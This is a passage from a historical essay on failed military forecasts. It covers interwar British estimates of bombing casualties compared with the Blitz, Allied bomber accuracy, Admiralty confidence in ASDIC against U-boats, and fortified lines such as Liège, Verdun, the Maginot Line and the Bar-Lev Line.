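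The expected weight of bombs rose much faster, as Titmuss shows in *The Expected Attack*. In the worst raid of the First World War, German aircraft dropped three tons on London. In 1924, planners assumed 100 tons in the first 24 hours, 75 in the next 24 and 50 a day after that. In 1937, the Air Staff expected Germany to have 1,710 bombers by April 1939, with a combined load of 2,250 tons a day. The Air Staff subtracted a third for raids on France and made further deductions for British defenses, bad weather and accidents, which left 644 tons a day.

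The Air Staff also allowed for an opening attack of 3,500 tons in 24 hours, because it thought Germans loved anything colossal. That was 50 percent more than it believed the entire German bomber force could drop in a day. In March 1939, the Air Ministry raised the estimated daily average to 700 tons for the first fortnight.

The last input was the length of the attack. In 1937 the Committee of Imperial Defence, which advised the cabinet on military planning, wanted to estimate the cost of compensating victims. It assumed 60 days of bombing and arrived at 600,000 killed and 1.2 million injured. Titmuss doesn't show the calculation, but 600 tons a day for 60 days, at 50 casualties per ton, gives exactly 1.8 million casualties, and a third of that is the 600,000 killed. Some later retellings, including one from the South African Military History Society, stretch the 60 days to six months.

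The figure of 700 tons a day came two years later, so it can't have been part of the 1937 calculation. Airminded's *The expected holocaust* shows that the later assumptions of 3,500 tons on the first day, 700 tons a day after that and 48 people killed or seriously wounded per ton imply more than two million casualties in two months.

In late 1938, the Home Office raised its multiplier to 72 casualties per ton, because 42 tons of bombs had reportedly caused 3,000 casualties in Barcelona that March. About six months later, before Britain entered the war, it received better evidence. Figures for almost the whole of the Spanish Civil War showed that 730 tons had fallen on Barcelona and caused 17.2 casualties per ton. Titmuss could not tell from the files whether all the departments that needed these figures ever saw them.

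There was even less evidence for the forecast of panic. On one night in February 1918, as many as 300,000 Londoners sheltered in Underground stations. Jones (2015), in *Air-raid casualties in the First World War*, treats this as a sensible precaution because their homes gave them little protection. Government planners saw it as a warning, and in 1924 they concluded that bombing would do far more damage to morale than to bodies and buildings. In 1934 Winston Churchill told Parliament that continuous bombing would drive at least three or four million people out of London. By 1938, the city's police commissioner wanted about 17,000 soldiers to control the crowds. A committee of psychiatrists suggested that there might be three mental casualties for every physical one, which implied three to four million cases in six months.

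### What the bombs did

Germany did not attack London in September 1939. The Blitz, Germany's sustained bombing of British cities, lasted from September 7, 1940, to May 1941. The table compares the 1937 estimate with figures from Titmuss's appendices on civilian casualties and the weight of bombs dropped. Within each row, the figures for deaths and bombs cover the same area and period.

| | Tons of bombs | Deaths | Deaths per ton |
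|---|---|---|---|
| 1937 estimate for 60 days | 36,000 (implied) | 600,000 | 16.7 |
| London region, 1940–41 | 8,200 | 20,083 | 2.4 |
| United Kingdom, 1940–41 | 57,046 | 44,652 | 0.8 |

The tonnages are uncertain because British officials had to infer most of them from the number of German flights. German records give much higher figures, which Basil Collier used in his official history of Britain's air defenses. His chapter *The Night Offensive Against London* reports that German aircraft aimed about 13,600 tons of high explosive at London by night before mid-November 1940. If that is right, those bombs killed at most one person per ton, because air raids killed 13,596 Londoners in all of 1940.

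Titmuss's estimate, in *Arithmetic of Stress*, is four to five deaths and ten to fifteen injuries per ton. It is higher than the London figure in the table partly because it counts only high explosive, not incendiaries. It is still less than a third of the death rate planners had assumed.

Titmuss thought the main error was in the casualty rate, and the national figures support him. By the end of 1941, German aircraft had dropped more bombs on the United Kingdom than the 1937 estimate implied, but fewer than 45,000 people had died.

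The planners also expected Germany to drop bombs at a much higher rate than it did. In October 1940, according to German records, about 230 tons a day fell on or near London, a third of the 700 tons forecast. The largest German claim for a single attack on the city was 1,184 tons, in April 1941, compared with the 3,500 tons expected on the first day. By the British count, piloted aircraft dropped fewer tons on London in the entire war than planners had predicted for the first fortnight.

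Shelters kept the casualty rate down, and so did evacuation and the slow pace of the attack, which reduced the number of people in the most dangerous places. Each ton of bombs caused about three casualties in the least crowded parts of the London region and about twenty in the most crowded. Night raids also caused fewer casualties than day raids, but this can't explain much of the error, because the Air Staff had taken its multiplier from night raids.

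Predictions of panic are harder to judge because nobody had defined panic. Many people left the cities or slept in the Underground, but there was no uncontrolled mass flight and no surge in psychiatric patients. Collier's chapter *The Night Offensive Against British Industry and Communications* describes Coventry after a raid that killed 554 people in one night. Two days later, officials provided transport for 10,000 people to leave the city center for the night. Only about 300 used it, though others had already left on their own.

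The planners had paid too little attention to housing. In London, each ton of high explosive drove about 115 people from their homes, 35 of them permanently. By June 1941, about 2.25 million people across the country had lost their homes at least temporarily. The government had sent local authorities a million burial forms before the war, but it had not expected so many homeless survivors.

### Interception by day and by night

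By day, radar removed the need to search Baldwin's 100 cubic miles. In 1940 a chain of radar stations along the coast could detect high-flying aircraft up to about 100 miles away. A raid detected 80 miles away and flying at 200 miles an hour gave the defenders 24 minutes' warning, so fighters could wait on the ground until controllers knew where to send them.

Hugh Dowding, the head of the RAF's Fighter Command, built the organization that turned radar reports into interceptions. Radar operators telephoned their readings to a filter room at Stanmore, near London, where staff combined conflicting reports into a single track for each raid. Group and sector headquarters plotted the tracks on map tables. Once the bombers crossed the coast, Observer Corps volunteers followed them by eye and ear. Sector controllers then guided the fighters by radio until the pilots could see the enemy. The new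 Hurricanes and Spitfires were also fast enough to catch German bombers, whose designers had expected them to outrun fighters.

Many bombers still got through. On September 7, 1940, several hundred German aircraft flew to London in daylight and set the docks on fire. Radar and fighters increased the losses on such raids, and a bombing campaign depends on using the same aircraft and crews repeatedly. After 14 raids without replacements, a force that loses 1 percent of its aircraft on each raid still has 87 percent of them, while one that loses 5 percent has less than half. Historic England dates the end of daylight bombing to October 1940, when the Luftwaffe, the German air force, could no longer sustain the losses, though Collier records smaller daylight attacks in good weather into the winter.

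At night, controllers could bring a fighter into the right area, but the pilot usually couldn't find the bomber. Douglas (1948), in *Air Operations by Fighter Command*, called the night bomber the most urgent problem for the air defenses in November 1940, the month he took over from Dowding. Some night fighters carried their own radar, but its range was at most about three and a half miles, and shorter at low altitude. Douglas explained that ground controllers had to bring the fighter to within three miles of the bomber, at roughly the same height, so that its radar could be of use.

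Controllers rarely had good enough information to do this. The coastal stations tracked aircraft over the sea, and inland observers' reports were too inaccurate, especially about height. Radar designed to guide night fighters over land did not arrive in substantial numbers until around the end of 1940. The Blenheim night fighter, a converted bomber, was often too slow to catch the aircraft it found, and its replacement, the Beaufighter, kept breaking down.

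On November 14, 1940, Germany sent 509 bombers to Coventry, and 449 reached it. British fighter crews flew 125 sorties that night, saw seven enemy aircraft and opened fire twice, but shot none down. Anti-aircraft gunners destroyed at least one bomber. Five nights later, a regular RAF squadron used airborne radar to shoot down a bomber, apparently for the first time. Night defenses had improved considerably by the spring of 1941, but Germany ended the Blitz mainly because it needed its bombers to invade the Soviet Union.

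### Allied bombers over Germany

British air commanders had also expected their own bombers to get through, but on December 18, 1939, German fighters shot down 12 of the 22 Wellington bombers that had flown to Wilhelmshaven in daylight. RAF Bomber Command then flew mostly at night, when it lost far fewer aircraft.

For more than a year, RAF Bomber Command relied heavily on crews' own reports of their success. In August 1941 a civil servant named D. M. Butt compared these reports with more than 600 photographs that the bombers had taken in June and July. Of the aircraft whose crews said they had attacked the target, only one in three had come within five miles of it. The figure was one in ten over the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, and one in fifteen on nights with a new moon.

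A circle with a five-mile radius covers about 78 square miles, whereas the Air Ministry had assumed before the war that a German squadron could drop 40 tons from 20,000 feet into a square with quarter-mile sides. Butt's figures show that a bomber could "get through" to the right country and still miss the city. The Luftwaffe had better navigation aids than Bomber Command in 1940, so the figures don't measure German accuracy.

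Bomber Command was already attacking whole cities as well as particular factories, and the Butt Report strengthened the case for doing so. New equipment improved navigation only gradually. According to Canada's official air force history, a good fix from Gee, a radio navigation aid, could only place a crew within a diamond three to four miles long. When crews bombed Cologne using only Gee in April 1942, some of their bombs fell ten miles away. On a raid on Berlin in August 1943, according to the Canadian history, only five of the 468 bombing photographs that analysts could place were within three miles of the aiming point. The raid still destroyed more than 2,000 houses.

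The most destructive raids came closer to the fears of the 1930s. In July and August 1943, Allied bombers dropped 8,600 short tons on Hamburg and started a firestorm. Some early estimates put the deaths at more than 60,000, while later ones are nearer 40,000. Even the higher estimate works out to fewer than eight deaths per ton, less than half the rate British planners had once assumed for every raid on a dense city.

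Darkness also gave British bombers less protection as German night fighters improved. On the night of March 30, 1944, Bomber Command sent 795 aircraft to Nuremberg and lost 95.

American commanders preferred to attack by day. They believed bombers in close formation, each with ten or more heavy machine guns, could fight their way to a target without an escort. On August 17, 1943, they sent 376 bombers to Schweinfurt and Regensburg and lost 60. On October 14, they sent 291 to Schweinfurt and lost another 60, about one in five. At that rate, a force without replacements shrinks by half in three raids. The Americans then stopped sending unescorted bombers deep into Germany.

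Long-range fighters allowed the Americans to resume daylight raids deep into Germany. Pilots could carry extra fuel in tanks that they dropped before combat, and by March 1944 the P-51 Mustang could fly to Berlin and back. Early in 1944 American commanders also allowed the fighters to leave the bombers and hunt for German aircraft, including on the ground. The Luftwaffe lost experienced pilots faster than it could replace them. By the summer American bombers could reach most of Germany in daylight with losses their commanders could accept, but only with an escort that American doctrine had considered unnecessary.

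### Whether the forecast defeated itself

The fear of bombing helped create some of the defenses that later disproved it. In 1934 A. P. Rowe, an Air Ministry official, read the ministry's files on air defense and warned that Britain was likely to lose any war that began in the next ten years unless scientists found a new method of air defense. The ministry appointed a committee of scientists under Henry Tizard. One of its members asked Robert Watson-Watt, a radio researcher, whether a radio beam could disable an aircraft or its crew. Watson-Watt reported that it couldn't, but that radio might locate one. In February 1935 he and his assistant, Arnold Wilkins, detected a bomber this way near Daventry. The Admiralty was much less worried about submarines in these years because it trusted sonar to find them.

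The same fear held back air defense. Through most of the 1930s, the Air Staff argued that money should go to bombers because the only defense was to bomb the enemy harder. In December 1937, despite the Air Staff's objections, Thomas Inskip, the minister who coordinated defense policy, persuaded the cabinet to give priority to fighters. One of his reasons was that fighters cost less.

The preparations that the forecast prompted explain only part of its error. Radar, fighters, shelters and evacuation all reduced the harm. During the Blitz, the casualty rate in London's outermost boroughs was only about a third of the rate in the center, so moving even a few miles away made a large difference. But the figures from Barcelona suggest that the casualty multiplier would have been too high even if nobody had prepared. The Air Staff had also overestimated the Luftwaffe. In September 1938 Hellmuth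 Felmy, the general responsible for planning a German air war against Britain, reported that his forces couldn't win one from bases in Germany. The Blitz became possible only after Germany had captured airfields in France and the Low Countries.

A surprise attack in 1939 might still have been worse than the Blitz. The history blog Airminded points out that British cities coped better after a few raids, and a sudden blow would have left them no time to learn. According to the blog, such an attack probably would not have forced Britain out of the war, and Germany lacked the aircraft for it and was busy in Poland.

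British ministers didn't have Felmy's report when Hitler threatened to attack Czechoslovakia in September 1938. Neville Chamberlain, the prime minister, told his cabinet that he had followed the Thames toward London on his flight home from Germany and imagined a German bomber on the same course. Workers dug trenches in London's parks, and officials handed out millions of gas masks. Most of the RAF's fighter squadrons still flew biplanes, and the radar chain covered only part of the coast. At the end of the month, Chamberlain agreed at Munich that Germany could take the Czechoslovak borderlands.

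Fear of bombing was one reason for that decision, but historians disagree about how much it mattered. Chamberlain also believed that Britain and France couldn't save Czechoslovakia, and he doubted that the British public or the dominions would support a war over it. A more accurate casualty estimate would have weakened only one of the arguments for giving way.

Baldwin's sentence was more accurate than the official estimates. In 1932 nobody in Britain had a workable way to find bombers in cloud or darkness, and this was still a problem when London and Coventry were bombed in 1940. He also told the man in the street that no power on earth could protect him from being bombed, which is a weaker claim than that bombing would win a war. But in the same speech he asked whose morale the first raids would shatter soonest, and said that the next war would wipe out European civilization, chiefly from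 the air. He was wrong to assume that the first raids would shatter morale, and wrong about European civilization. He was also wrong to say "always", because by 1935 radar had begun to undermine his reasoning about interception.

His original claim came closest to being literally true late in the war. In September 1944 Germany began firing V-2s at London, uncrewed rockets that fell too fast for fighters or guns to stop. By Titmuss's count, 518 landed in the London region before Allied troops captured the launching sites in March 1945.

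## British confidence in ASDIC, 1919 to 1943

In 1937, the year British officials estimated that bombing would kill 600,000 people, the Admiralty was much more optimistic about the submarine threat. The Naval Staff assured an official committee on the defense of shipping that submarines "should never again be able to present us with the problem" of 1917, according to *The Development of Sea-Air Co-operation*, a chapter of Stephen Roskill's official history of the war at sea. In April 1917, German submarines, or U-boats, had sunk more than 800,000 tons of shipping, and the head of the Royal Navy had feared that Britain would lose the war.

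The Naval Staff's confidence came from ASDIC, the British name for active sonar, which finds a submerged submarine by sending out sound and timing the echo. Scientists had developed it at the end of the First World War, too late to use it in action. Williamson Murray, in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Neither Navy Was Ready* (1981), quotes another Naval Staff claim from 1937, that the new defenses largely robbed submarines of "their chief advantage, i.e., their invisibility". The assurance about 1917 was a broader claim, because it concerned a whole campaign, which depended on much more than whether the device worked.

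At the time, the Air Staff doubted that escorts with ASDIC would be enough to protect convoys. *The Submarine*, a December 1937 article in New Zealand's *Evening Post*, warned that destroying a submarine after detecting it was still a problem with "no certain solution".

### Finding a submarine by its echo

An ASDIC set sent a short pulse of high-pitched sound into the water from under the ship's hull. Sound travels through seawater at about 1,500 meters a second, so an echo that returned after two seconds came from an object 1,500 meters away. The direction of the beam gave the object's bearing.

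The ASDIC beam was narrow, so the operator had to turn it a little at a time and listen after each pulse. If he turned it five degrees at a time and waited two seconds for an echo, searching the half-circle ahead would take 36 pulses and 72 seconds, during which a ship at 15 knots would travel about 550 meters. Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, gives a maximum range of 3,500 yards (3,200 meters), but crews often got much less. Layers of warm and cold water bent the beam away from submarines. Wrecks and shoals of fish returned false echoes, and a ship that went too fast drowned out the real ones with its own noise.

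The worst difficulty was that a ship lost contact with a deep submarine just before attacking it. The ASDIC beam pointed almost horizontally, so it passed above the submarine as the ship came close. The ship then dropped its depth charges from the stern, after it had sailed over the target. If the lower edge of the beam sloped down at ten degrees, a ship would lose a submarine 100 meters deep from about 570 meters away. At 15 knots, the ship would take 74 seconds to cover that distance, and a depth charge sinking at three meters a second would take another 33 seconds to reach the submarine's depth. In that time a submarine moving at only four knots could travel 220 meters, and a depth charge usually had to explode within about seven meters to break the hull.

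ASDIC was also "almost useless" against a submarine on the surface, in the official history's words. Most of the submarine's hull was close to the waterline, where waves and ships' wakes hid its echo.

### From exercise areas to the open ocean

According to Murray, the Royal Navy tested its anti-submarine tactics only by day, in good weather, for short periods and in limited areas. The exercises dealt almost entirely with protecting the battle fleet, and very little with slow merchant convoys. They also reflected a belief that submarines would attack while submerged. Vice Admiral Arthur Hezlet recalls in *British and Allied Submarine Operations in World War II* that Britain's own submariners thought a submerged attack in daylight was the most effective. But they also experimented with group tactics and exercised at night against unlit ships in 1938 and 1939, so the navy had already considered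 other kinds of attack.

An exercise in a small area can show that a crew can find a submarine it knows is nearby, but it provides little evidence about finding one in the Atlantic. Franklin (2001) argues in *British anti submarine tactics 1926-1940* that the navy's specialists understood this. They thought a ship with ASDIC had a fair chance against a submarine accurately reported within about ten miles, but they didn't think ships could clear even small areas of submarines. The strategic planners, however, believed ships could search wide areas of ocean.

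A ship that can detect a submarine 1,500 yards away on either side searches a strip about one and a half nautical miles wide. At 15 knots, four such ships cover roughly 90 square miles an hour. They need about three and a half hours to search a circle with a ten-mile radius, but almost four months to search a square of ocean 500 miles on a side, and the submarines can move while they search.

The war plans of January 1939 called convoy a "well-proved" method and prepared for it. But they also proposed organizing ships and aircraft into hunting units around the British Isles, as Roskill reports in *Allied and Enemy War Plans and Dispositions*. ASDIC gave these units mixed results in the first weeks of the war, when U-boats attacked two aircraft carriers. On September 14, 1939, a U-boat fired at the *Ark Royal* and missed. Nearby destroyers found it with ASDIC and sank it. Three days later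 another U-boat sank the *Courageous*, which was hunting submarines with only two destroyers beside her. More than 500 of her crew died. The destroyers attacked the U-boat for hours, but it escaped.

### Night attacks on the surface

Most German naval planners shared the British view of ASDIC. A German study from 1939, which Murray quotes, assumed that British detection gear made torpedo attacks on a convoy "impossible". Germany began the war with 26 submarines able to operate in the Atlantic. British overconfidence may have helped Britain if it persuaded the Germans to build fewer U-boats, but there were other reasons for the small number. Hitler had told his admirals not to expect war before about 1944, the admirals preferred battleships, and a dispute over the best size of submarine almost stopped construction in 1937.

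Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, was the main exception. He wanted as many small submarines as possible on the trade routes, and he planned for them to attack at night on the surface. Surfaced attacks had already accounted for about two-thirds of sinkings in 1918, and the British had captured Dönitz that October after he attacked a convoy at night. He described the tactic in a book he published early in 1939.

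A surfaced U-boat was hard for ASDIC to find and much faster than a submerged one. The most common type could make about 17 knots on the surface but less than half that underwater, and only for a short time. Many convoys moved at seven to ten knots, and the corvettes escorting them could reach about 16. A surfaced U-boat could therefore overtake a convoy, attack it and outrun many of its escorts.

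Dönitz used this speed to gather U-boats into groups known as wolfpacks. He spread them in a line across a convoy's likely route. The first crew to see the convoy reported it by radio and followed at a distance, while headquarters directed the others toward it. Once they had assembled, each commander attacked independently, according to the Naval Submarine League. The method required a lot of radio traffic, but Dönitz believed his coded signals were too short for the enemy to locate the senders.

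*Night Surfaced Attacks on Convoys*, a chapter of an American study of anti-submarine warfare, says the Germans also changed tactics in the summer of 1940 because heavy losses had taught them that submerged U-boats were vulnerable to ASDIC. If so, the device's success against submerged boats drove them to the surface, where it could hardly detect them. That October, U-boats sank 38 ships from three convoys without losing a boat, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Escort Convoy Still Only Way*.

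### The reversal of 1943

The table gives rounded totals for all oceans. Shipping tonnage measures a ship's internal volume, not its weight. Historians' counts of U-boat losses differ slightly.

| Year | Merchant ships sunk by U-boats | Million tons | U-boats lost | Ships sunk per U-boat lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 471 | 2.2 | 24 | 20 |
| 1941 | 432 | 2.2 | 35 | 12 |
| 1942 | 1,160 | 6.3 | 86 | 13 |
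| 1943 | 463 | 2.6 | about 240 | 2 |

U-boats had also sunk about 6 million tons in 1917, so the Naval Staff's assurance was wrong if judged by tonnage. But the 1942 total is a poor measure of ASDIC, because hundreds of the ships lost that year were sunk off the American coast and in the Caribbean, where the United States was slow to organize convoys and many ships sailed alone.

The Allies reversed the result largely by finding submarines on the surface. Early radar sets on escorts used a wavelength of about a meter and a half and often missed a U-boat's low hull. In 1941 the Royal Navy began fitting sets with a wavelength of about ten centimeters. With an antenna of the same width, a wavelength fifteen times shorter gives a beam about fifteen times narrower, which makes a small object easier to pick out. The new sets could detect a surfaced U-boat two miles or more away in darkness or fog.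 The Germans fitted their boats with receivers that warned of the older radar but couldn't detect the new kind.

Dönitz was wrong about his short signals. Shore stations could take bearings on them, and by 1942 a growing number of escorts carried their own direction finders. A single bearing didn't give a U-boat's position, but an escort could follow it and force the shadowing boat to dive and lose the convoy. British codebreakers also read many German naval messages, which helped the Admiralty route convoys around the wolfpacks, though the Germans were reading British convoy signals too.

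Aircraft also forced U-boats to dive, and sank many of them. In the spring of 1943, long-range Liberators and small escort carriers began to close the mid-Atlantic gap, which most land-based aircraft couldn't reach.

Once a U-boat had submerged, ASDIC became useful again, and the navy found ways to attack without losing contact. The Hedgehog, which entered service in 1942, threw 24 small bombs ahead of the ship while the operator could still hear the target. The bombs exploded only if they hit something, so a miss didn't fill the water with noise. Over the war, British ships sank about one submarine for every sixty depth-charge attacks and one for every six Hedgehog attacks. Captain Frederic John Walker devised the creeping attack, which needed no new weapon. One ship stayed back and tracked the submarine with ASDIC while guiding a second ship, which had its ASDIC switched off, slowly over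 the target.

Crews also had to learn to use all this equipment together. In early 1942 the navy set up the Western Approaches Tactical Unit in Liverpool under Gilbert Roberts, a retired commander. Historic UK's *Wrens, Wargames and the Battle of the Atlantic* describes its small staff of retired officers and members of the Women's Royal Naval Service, known as Wrens. Officers playing the escort commanders stood behind screens that limited their view of the game on the floor to what they would have seen at sea. The Wrens moved the model ships and often played the U-boats.

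Roberts began with reports from sea that U-boats were hitting ships in the middle of convoys, although many officers assumed that the U-boats fired from outside. He compared the positions of the sunken ships with the range of German torpedoes and tried different attacks on the floor. In the attack that fitted best, a U-boat approached from behind on the surface, entered the columns of merchant ships, fired at close range and then dived to let the convoy pass over it. Escorts usually responded by racing outward to search, which took them away from the submarine. Roberts and his staff worked out a new response, codenamed Raspberry, in which the escorts searched close around the convoy and behind it in a practiced pattern. The unit went on to teach its tactics to thousands of officers.

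According to a review by Fighting Sailor (2020), Simon Parkin's *A Game of Birds and Wolves* credits Roberts with changing the course of the war. That is hard to establish because new radar, aircraft, weapons and escorts arrived over the same eighteen months. The reasoning about the U-boats' positions is better evidence of the games' value than the later fall in losses. Roberts had run wargames at the navy's Tactical School in Portsmouth before the war, so the navy could have played out a night attack on a convoy years earlier.

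These changes worked together in the defense of convoy ONS 5. In early May 1943 more than thirty U-boats gathered against the convoy and sank about a dozen ships. After fog set in, the escorts could find the U-boats by radar while the German crews could barely see, and in one night the British sank four boats without losing another merchant ship. Germany lost about forty U-boats that month, and on May 24 Dönitz withdrew most of the rest from the North Atlantic convoy routes.

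### The device and the shortage of escorts

Franklin objects to the usual story, which he traces to Roskill, that faith in ASDIC led the navy to neglect the submarine threat between the wars. He finds that the navy did a great deal of tactical work and had trained specialists in place by 1939. In the first nine months of the war, a U-boat that revealed itself near ships with ASDIC stood a good chance of being sunk or damaged. He argues that the navy knew of the danger of night surface attacks but had no effective answer until radar. His later book, *Britain's Anti-submarine Capability 1919-1939* (2003), again disputes that the navy failed to anticipate the threat.

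This is a good defense of the specialists, but it makes the Naval Staff look worse, because if people in the navy knew of an attack they couldn't counter, the staff had less excuse for its assurance in 1937. Franklin himself blames the staff's organization for keeping the specialists' doubts from the planners, and he thinks the planners wasted ships on patrols instead of using them to escort convoys. Even without radar, the navy had some defense in aircraft. U-boats had sunk few ships under air cover in 1918, but in the 1930s the Admiralty worried more about German surface warships and wanted maritime aircraft to watch the exits from the North Sea first.

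The surviving records make it harder to say who knew what. A staff historian recalls in *Some Reflections upon the Battle of the Atlantic, 1939-1945* (The Naval Review) that the Admiralty forbade him to criticize any policy or person involved. He also learned that someone had burned the plots from the U-boat tracking room on the night Germany surrendered.

The shortage of escorts was a separate problem. Britain had about 220 vessels with ASDIC in September 1939, whereas the Allies had used more than 3,000 craft of all kinds against submarines in 1918. Overconfidence explains part of the gap. In 1938 the naval writer Russell Grenfell warned that the Admiralty was building too many battleships and heavy cruisers and too few small ships. The Admiralty didn't greatly increase its anti-submarine forces until 1939. But tight budgets had also held back building for years, and the Admiralty had to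 prepare for Italy and Japan as well as Germany. After France fell, U-boats could sail from ports on the Bay of Biscay, much closer to the convoys, while the Royal Navy kept destroyers at home in case of invasion. Even a perfect understanding of ASDIC in 1937 would not have enabled the Admiralty to predict these changes.

U-boat attacks on two convoys in October 1940 help to distinguish the effects of too few escorts from the limits of ASDIC. SC 7 crossed most of the Atlantic with one sloop, never had more than five escorts, and lost 20 of its 35 ships. HX 79 had about ten escorts when the U-boats struck and lost 12 of 49. HX 79's much smaller share of losses fits the physicist Patrick Blackett's later calculation that raising the average escort from six ships to nine would cut losses by about a quarter. But HX 79's escorts had not trained together, their crews could not see in the dark,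 and they sank no U-boats.

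## Fortified lines, from Liège to the Bar-Lev Line

Governments have relied too much on fixed defenses, just as European armies before 1914 relied too much on attack. Attackers can break through a fortified line or go around it. Even a line that works as its builders promised can leave a country exposed if commanders rely on it and neglect the troops behind it.

### Liège and Verdun

In the 1880s the Belgian engineer Henri Brialmont designed a ring of twelve forts around Liège. He built them of concrete without steel reinforcement and meant them to withstand shells of up to 21 centimeters, the largest that guns movable by road could then fire. By 1914 the German army had 42-centimeter howitzers. A shell of the same shape with twice the diameter has eight times the volume. Two of these howitzers opened fire on August 12, and the last fort surrendered four days later. One shell set off the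 magazine of Fort Loncin and killed about 350 men.

The big howitzers were only part of the reason Liège fell. German infantry had already passed between the forts and entered the city on August 7, when the Belgians still held all twelve forts. The Belgian field division that should have defended the gaps had withdrawn the day before. Two forts then surrendered under fire from 21-centimeter guns, the size Brialmont had planned for. Bad ventilation also weakened the forts, because dust and fumes could drive out a garrison while its fort was still standing.

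The French high command concluded from Liège, and from the quick loss of Namur and Antwerp, that forts were traps for the men inside. In August 1915 it began stripping the forts around Verdun of guns and soldiers. When the Germans attacked there in February 1916, a few dozen of them captured Douaumont, the largest fort, from a garrison of fewer than sixty.

French engineers had strengthened Verdun's main forts with thick concrete, and they withstood 42-centimeter shells far better than the forts at Liège had. The garrison of Fort Vaux held out until June 1916, when it ran out of water. Many French officers concluded that well-built forts could stop a modern army if troops also held the ground between them. That conclusion was reasonable, although French 40-centimeter shells pierced German-held Douaumont that October.

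### What the Maginot Line was for

In 1930, France began large-scale work on the Maginot Line, a chain of underground forts along its border with Germany. It was named after André Maginot, the war minister who persuaded parliament to fund it. France had about 39 million people and Germany about 70 million, so French planners wanted forts that would let them defend the border with fewer soldiers. They also needed to protect the industry of Alsace and Lorraine and to hold off an attack during the two or three weeks it would take to mobilize the army. If the forts were strong enough, Germany would have to attack through Belgium instead, and France could fight there rather than on its own soil.

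In January 1930, parliament approved 2.9 billion francs for the Maginot Line by 274 votes to 26, according to History Is Now Magazine. EBSCO's *Maginot Line Is Built* reports that the cost had doubled by 1940, which fits the range of 5 to 7 billion francs in The National Interest's *The Maginot Line*. Cardiff University's *The Maginot Line* puts the cost at more than €7 billion in today's prices. In 1936 the government also approved a rearmament program of 14 billion francs, so spending on the line can't have been the only reason that French tank divisions were new and badly prepared in 1940, though people often blame it for the army's weaknesses that year.

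No large Maginot Line fort on the German border fell to an assault before the armistice of June 1940, and some garrisons surrendered only when the French high command ordered them to. The National Interest, which is scathing about the line, concedes that the large forts could hold out. But in May the Germans took La Ferté, a small fort at the line's western tip, and its garrison of more than 100 men died, most of them from suffocation. In June, after the French field armies had begun to withdraw, German troops broke through weakly fortified stretches along the Saar and the Rhine, then attacked some of the smaller forts from behind, where there were fewer guns.

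### The German change of plan

Germany's first plan for an attack in the west, from October 1939, sent the main force through central Belgium, where the French expected it. In January 1940 a German officer carrying parts of the plan crash-landed in Belgium, and Hitler postponed the attack. Erich von Manstein, an army group's chief of staff, had been arguing that most of the tanks should go through the Ardennes, a hilly forest north of the Maginot Line, and then race to the Channel behind the Allied armies. Hitler heard his case in February, and the army adopted a version of his plan that month.

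Maurice Gamelin, the French commander in chief, meanwhile made his own plan bolder. Belgium had returned to neutrality in 1936 and would not let Allied troops in before a German attack, so the troops would have to hurry forward once the attack began. In March 1940 Gamelin extended the advance to the southern Netherlands and gave this task to the Seventh Army, which had been his best mobile reserve.

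On May 10 the Germans invaded the Low Countries, and the best Allied divisions moved north to meet them. German tanks coming through the Ardennes reached the Meuse River at Sedan on May 12. French commanders thought the Germans would need a week or more to bring up enough artillery for a crossing. Instead of waiting for the artillery, the Germans bombed the French positions from the air for most of May 13, and their infantry crossed that afternoon. Many of the French soldiers there were older reservists in unfinished bunkers, and some of them fled that evening. The Germans reached the Channel a week later.

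The Germans bypassed the Maginot Line, as its planners had intended, but they took a route the French had left weakly defended. In 1938 General André-Gaston Prételat had run a map exercise in which German forces reached the Meuse through the Ardennes in 60 hours and crossed it a day later. Gamelin thought this estimate too pessimistic, but it was nearly exact.

Kevin Passmore, who has written a history of the line, argues in Unseen Histories' *What Was The Maginot Line?* that the advance into Belgium owed much to a rejection of defensiveness, though the line's importance in French military structures hampered the operation. He disagrees with earlier historians, who blamed a "Maginot mentality", meaning a habit of waiting behind concrete. The positions of the armies support both of his points. Gamelin sent his reserve forward to seek a battle, but although the line was meant to save manpower,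 he also left more than thirty divisions behind it, facing fewer than twenty German ones.

### Whether France was likely to lose

The Harvard historian Ernest May (2000) argues in *Strange Victory* that Germany's success is what needs explaining. He points out that the German forces were measurably inferior to those of France and its allies, even in tanks, and that Germany's top commanders considered the attack a long-odds gamble. Kirkus Reviews, summarizing his argument in its review of the book, says that a French defeat was "almost inconceivable" to almost everyone involved.

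May argued against an older view, which StrategyPage's *Book Review* traces to the French historian Marc Bloch, that a demoralized France was ready to collapse. French losses count against that view. About 124,000 French soldiers died in six weeks, according to BookPage, and most units fought bravely.

May is mostly right about the numbers. The Allies had roughly 4,000 tanks to Germany's 2,400, and nearly twice as many guns. But Germany had more modern aircraft ready at the front, so the publisher of May's book goes too far in claiming that France and its allies were superior "in every measurable dimension". Tank counts also leave out radios, which most German tanks had, while many French crews had to signal with flags or wait for orders.

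The German generals' doubts are weaker evidence than they seem. The generals objected in the autumn of 1939, when Hitler demanded an immediate attack that would probably have led to a head-on battle in central Belgium. The French "were prepared to fight" that battle, according to Publishers Weekly's *Strange Victory*. Some generals still had doubts after the plan changed, but Franz Halder, the army's chief of staff, had come to support the new plan by the spring.

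We can't tell from one outcome whether Germany's chances were one in four or three in four, but the details of the Meuse crossings give some evidence. At Sedan, some German attempts failed at first, and a quick French counterattack might have destroyed the small bridgehead. However, the Germans also crossed near Dinant and at Monthermé the same day, so their success didn't depend only on luck at Sedan.

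Whether confidence in France was justified depends on the date of the forecast. When Daladier described a deadlock, about three months into the war, the Germans still planned to attack where the Allies were strongest, and he had good reason to expect them to fail. By May 10, 1940, Gamelin had committed his reserve to the Netherlands and left weak divisions at Sedan. Someone who knew both plans that morning would have been much less confident in France. This fits May's view that the Allies' major error was to misunderstand German intentions, as the University of Sydney's *Ernest May, ‘Strange Victory’* reports.

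"America's *Strange Victory*", a critical review, objects that May tells an entirely military story and leaves out the bitter conflict among French politicians. The omission matters more for explaining the armistice than the defeat at Sedan, because France still had a navy and an empire in June 1940, and some ministers wanted to go on fighting from North Africa.

### The Bar-Lev Line

Israel captured the Sinai Peninsula from Egypt in 1967 and then fortified its side of the Suez Canal. The Bar-Lev Line, named after the army's chief of staff, consisted of small forts behind a sand wall up to 80 feet high. The wall sloped at up to 65 degrees, too steep for vehicles, so Egyptian tanks would have to wait for engineers to cut gaps in it. According to 20th Century Wars, Israeli planners thought this would take 24 to 48 hours, long enough for their forces to react and turn back the invasion. The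 National puts the estimate at 12 hours to two days.

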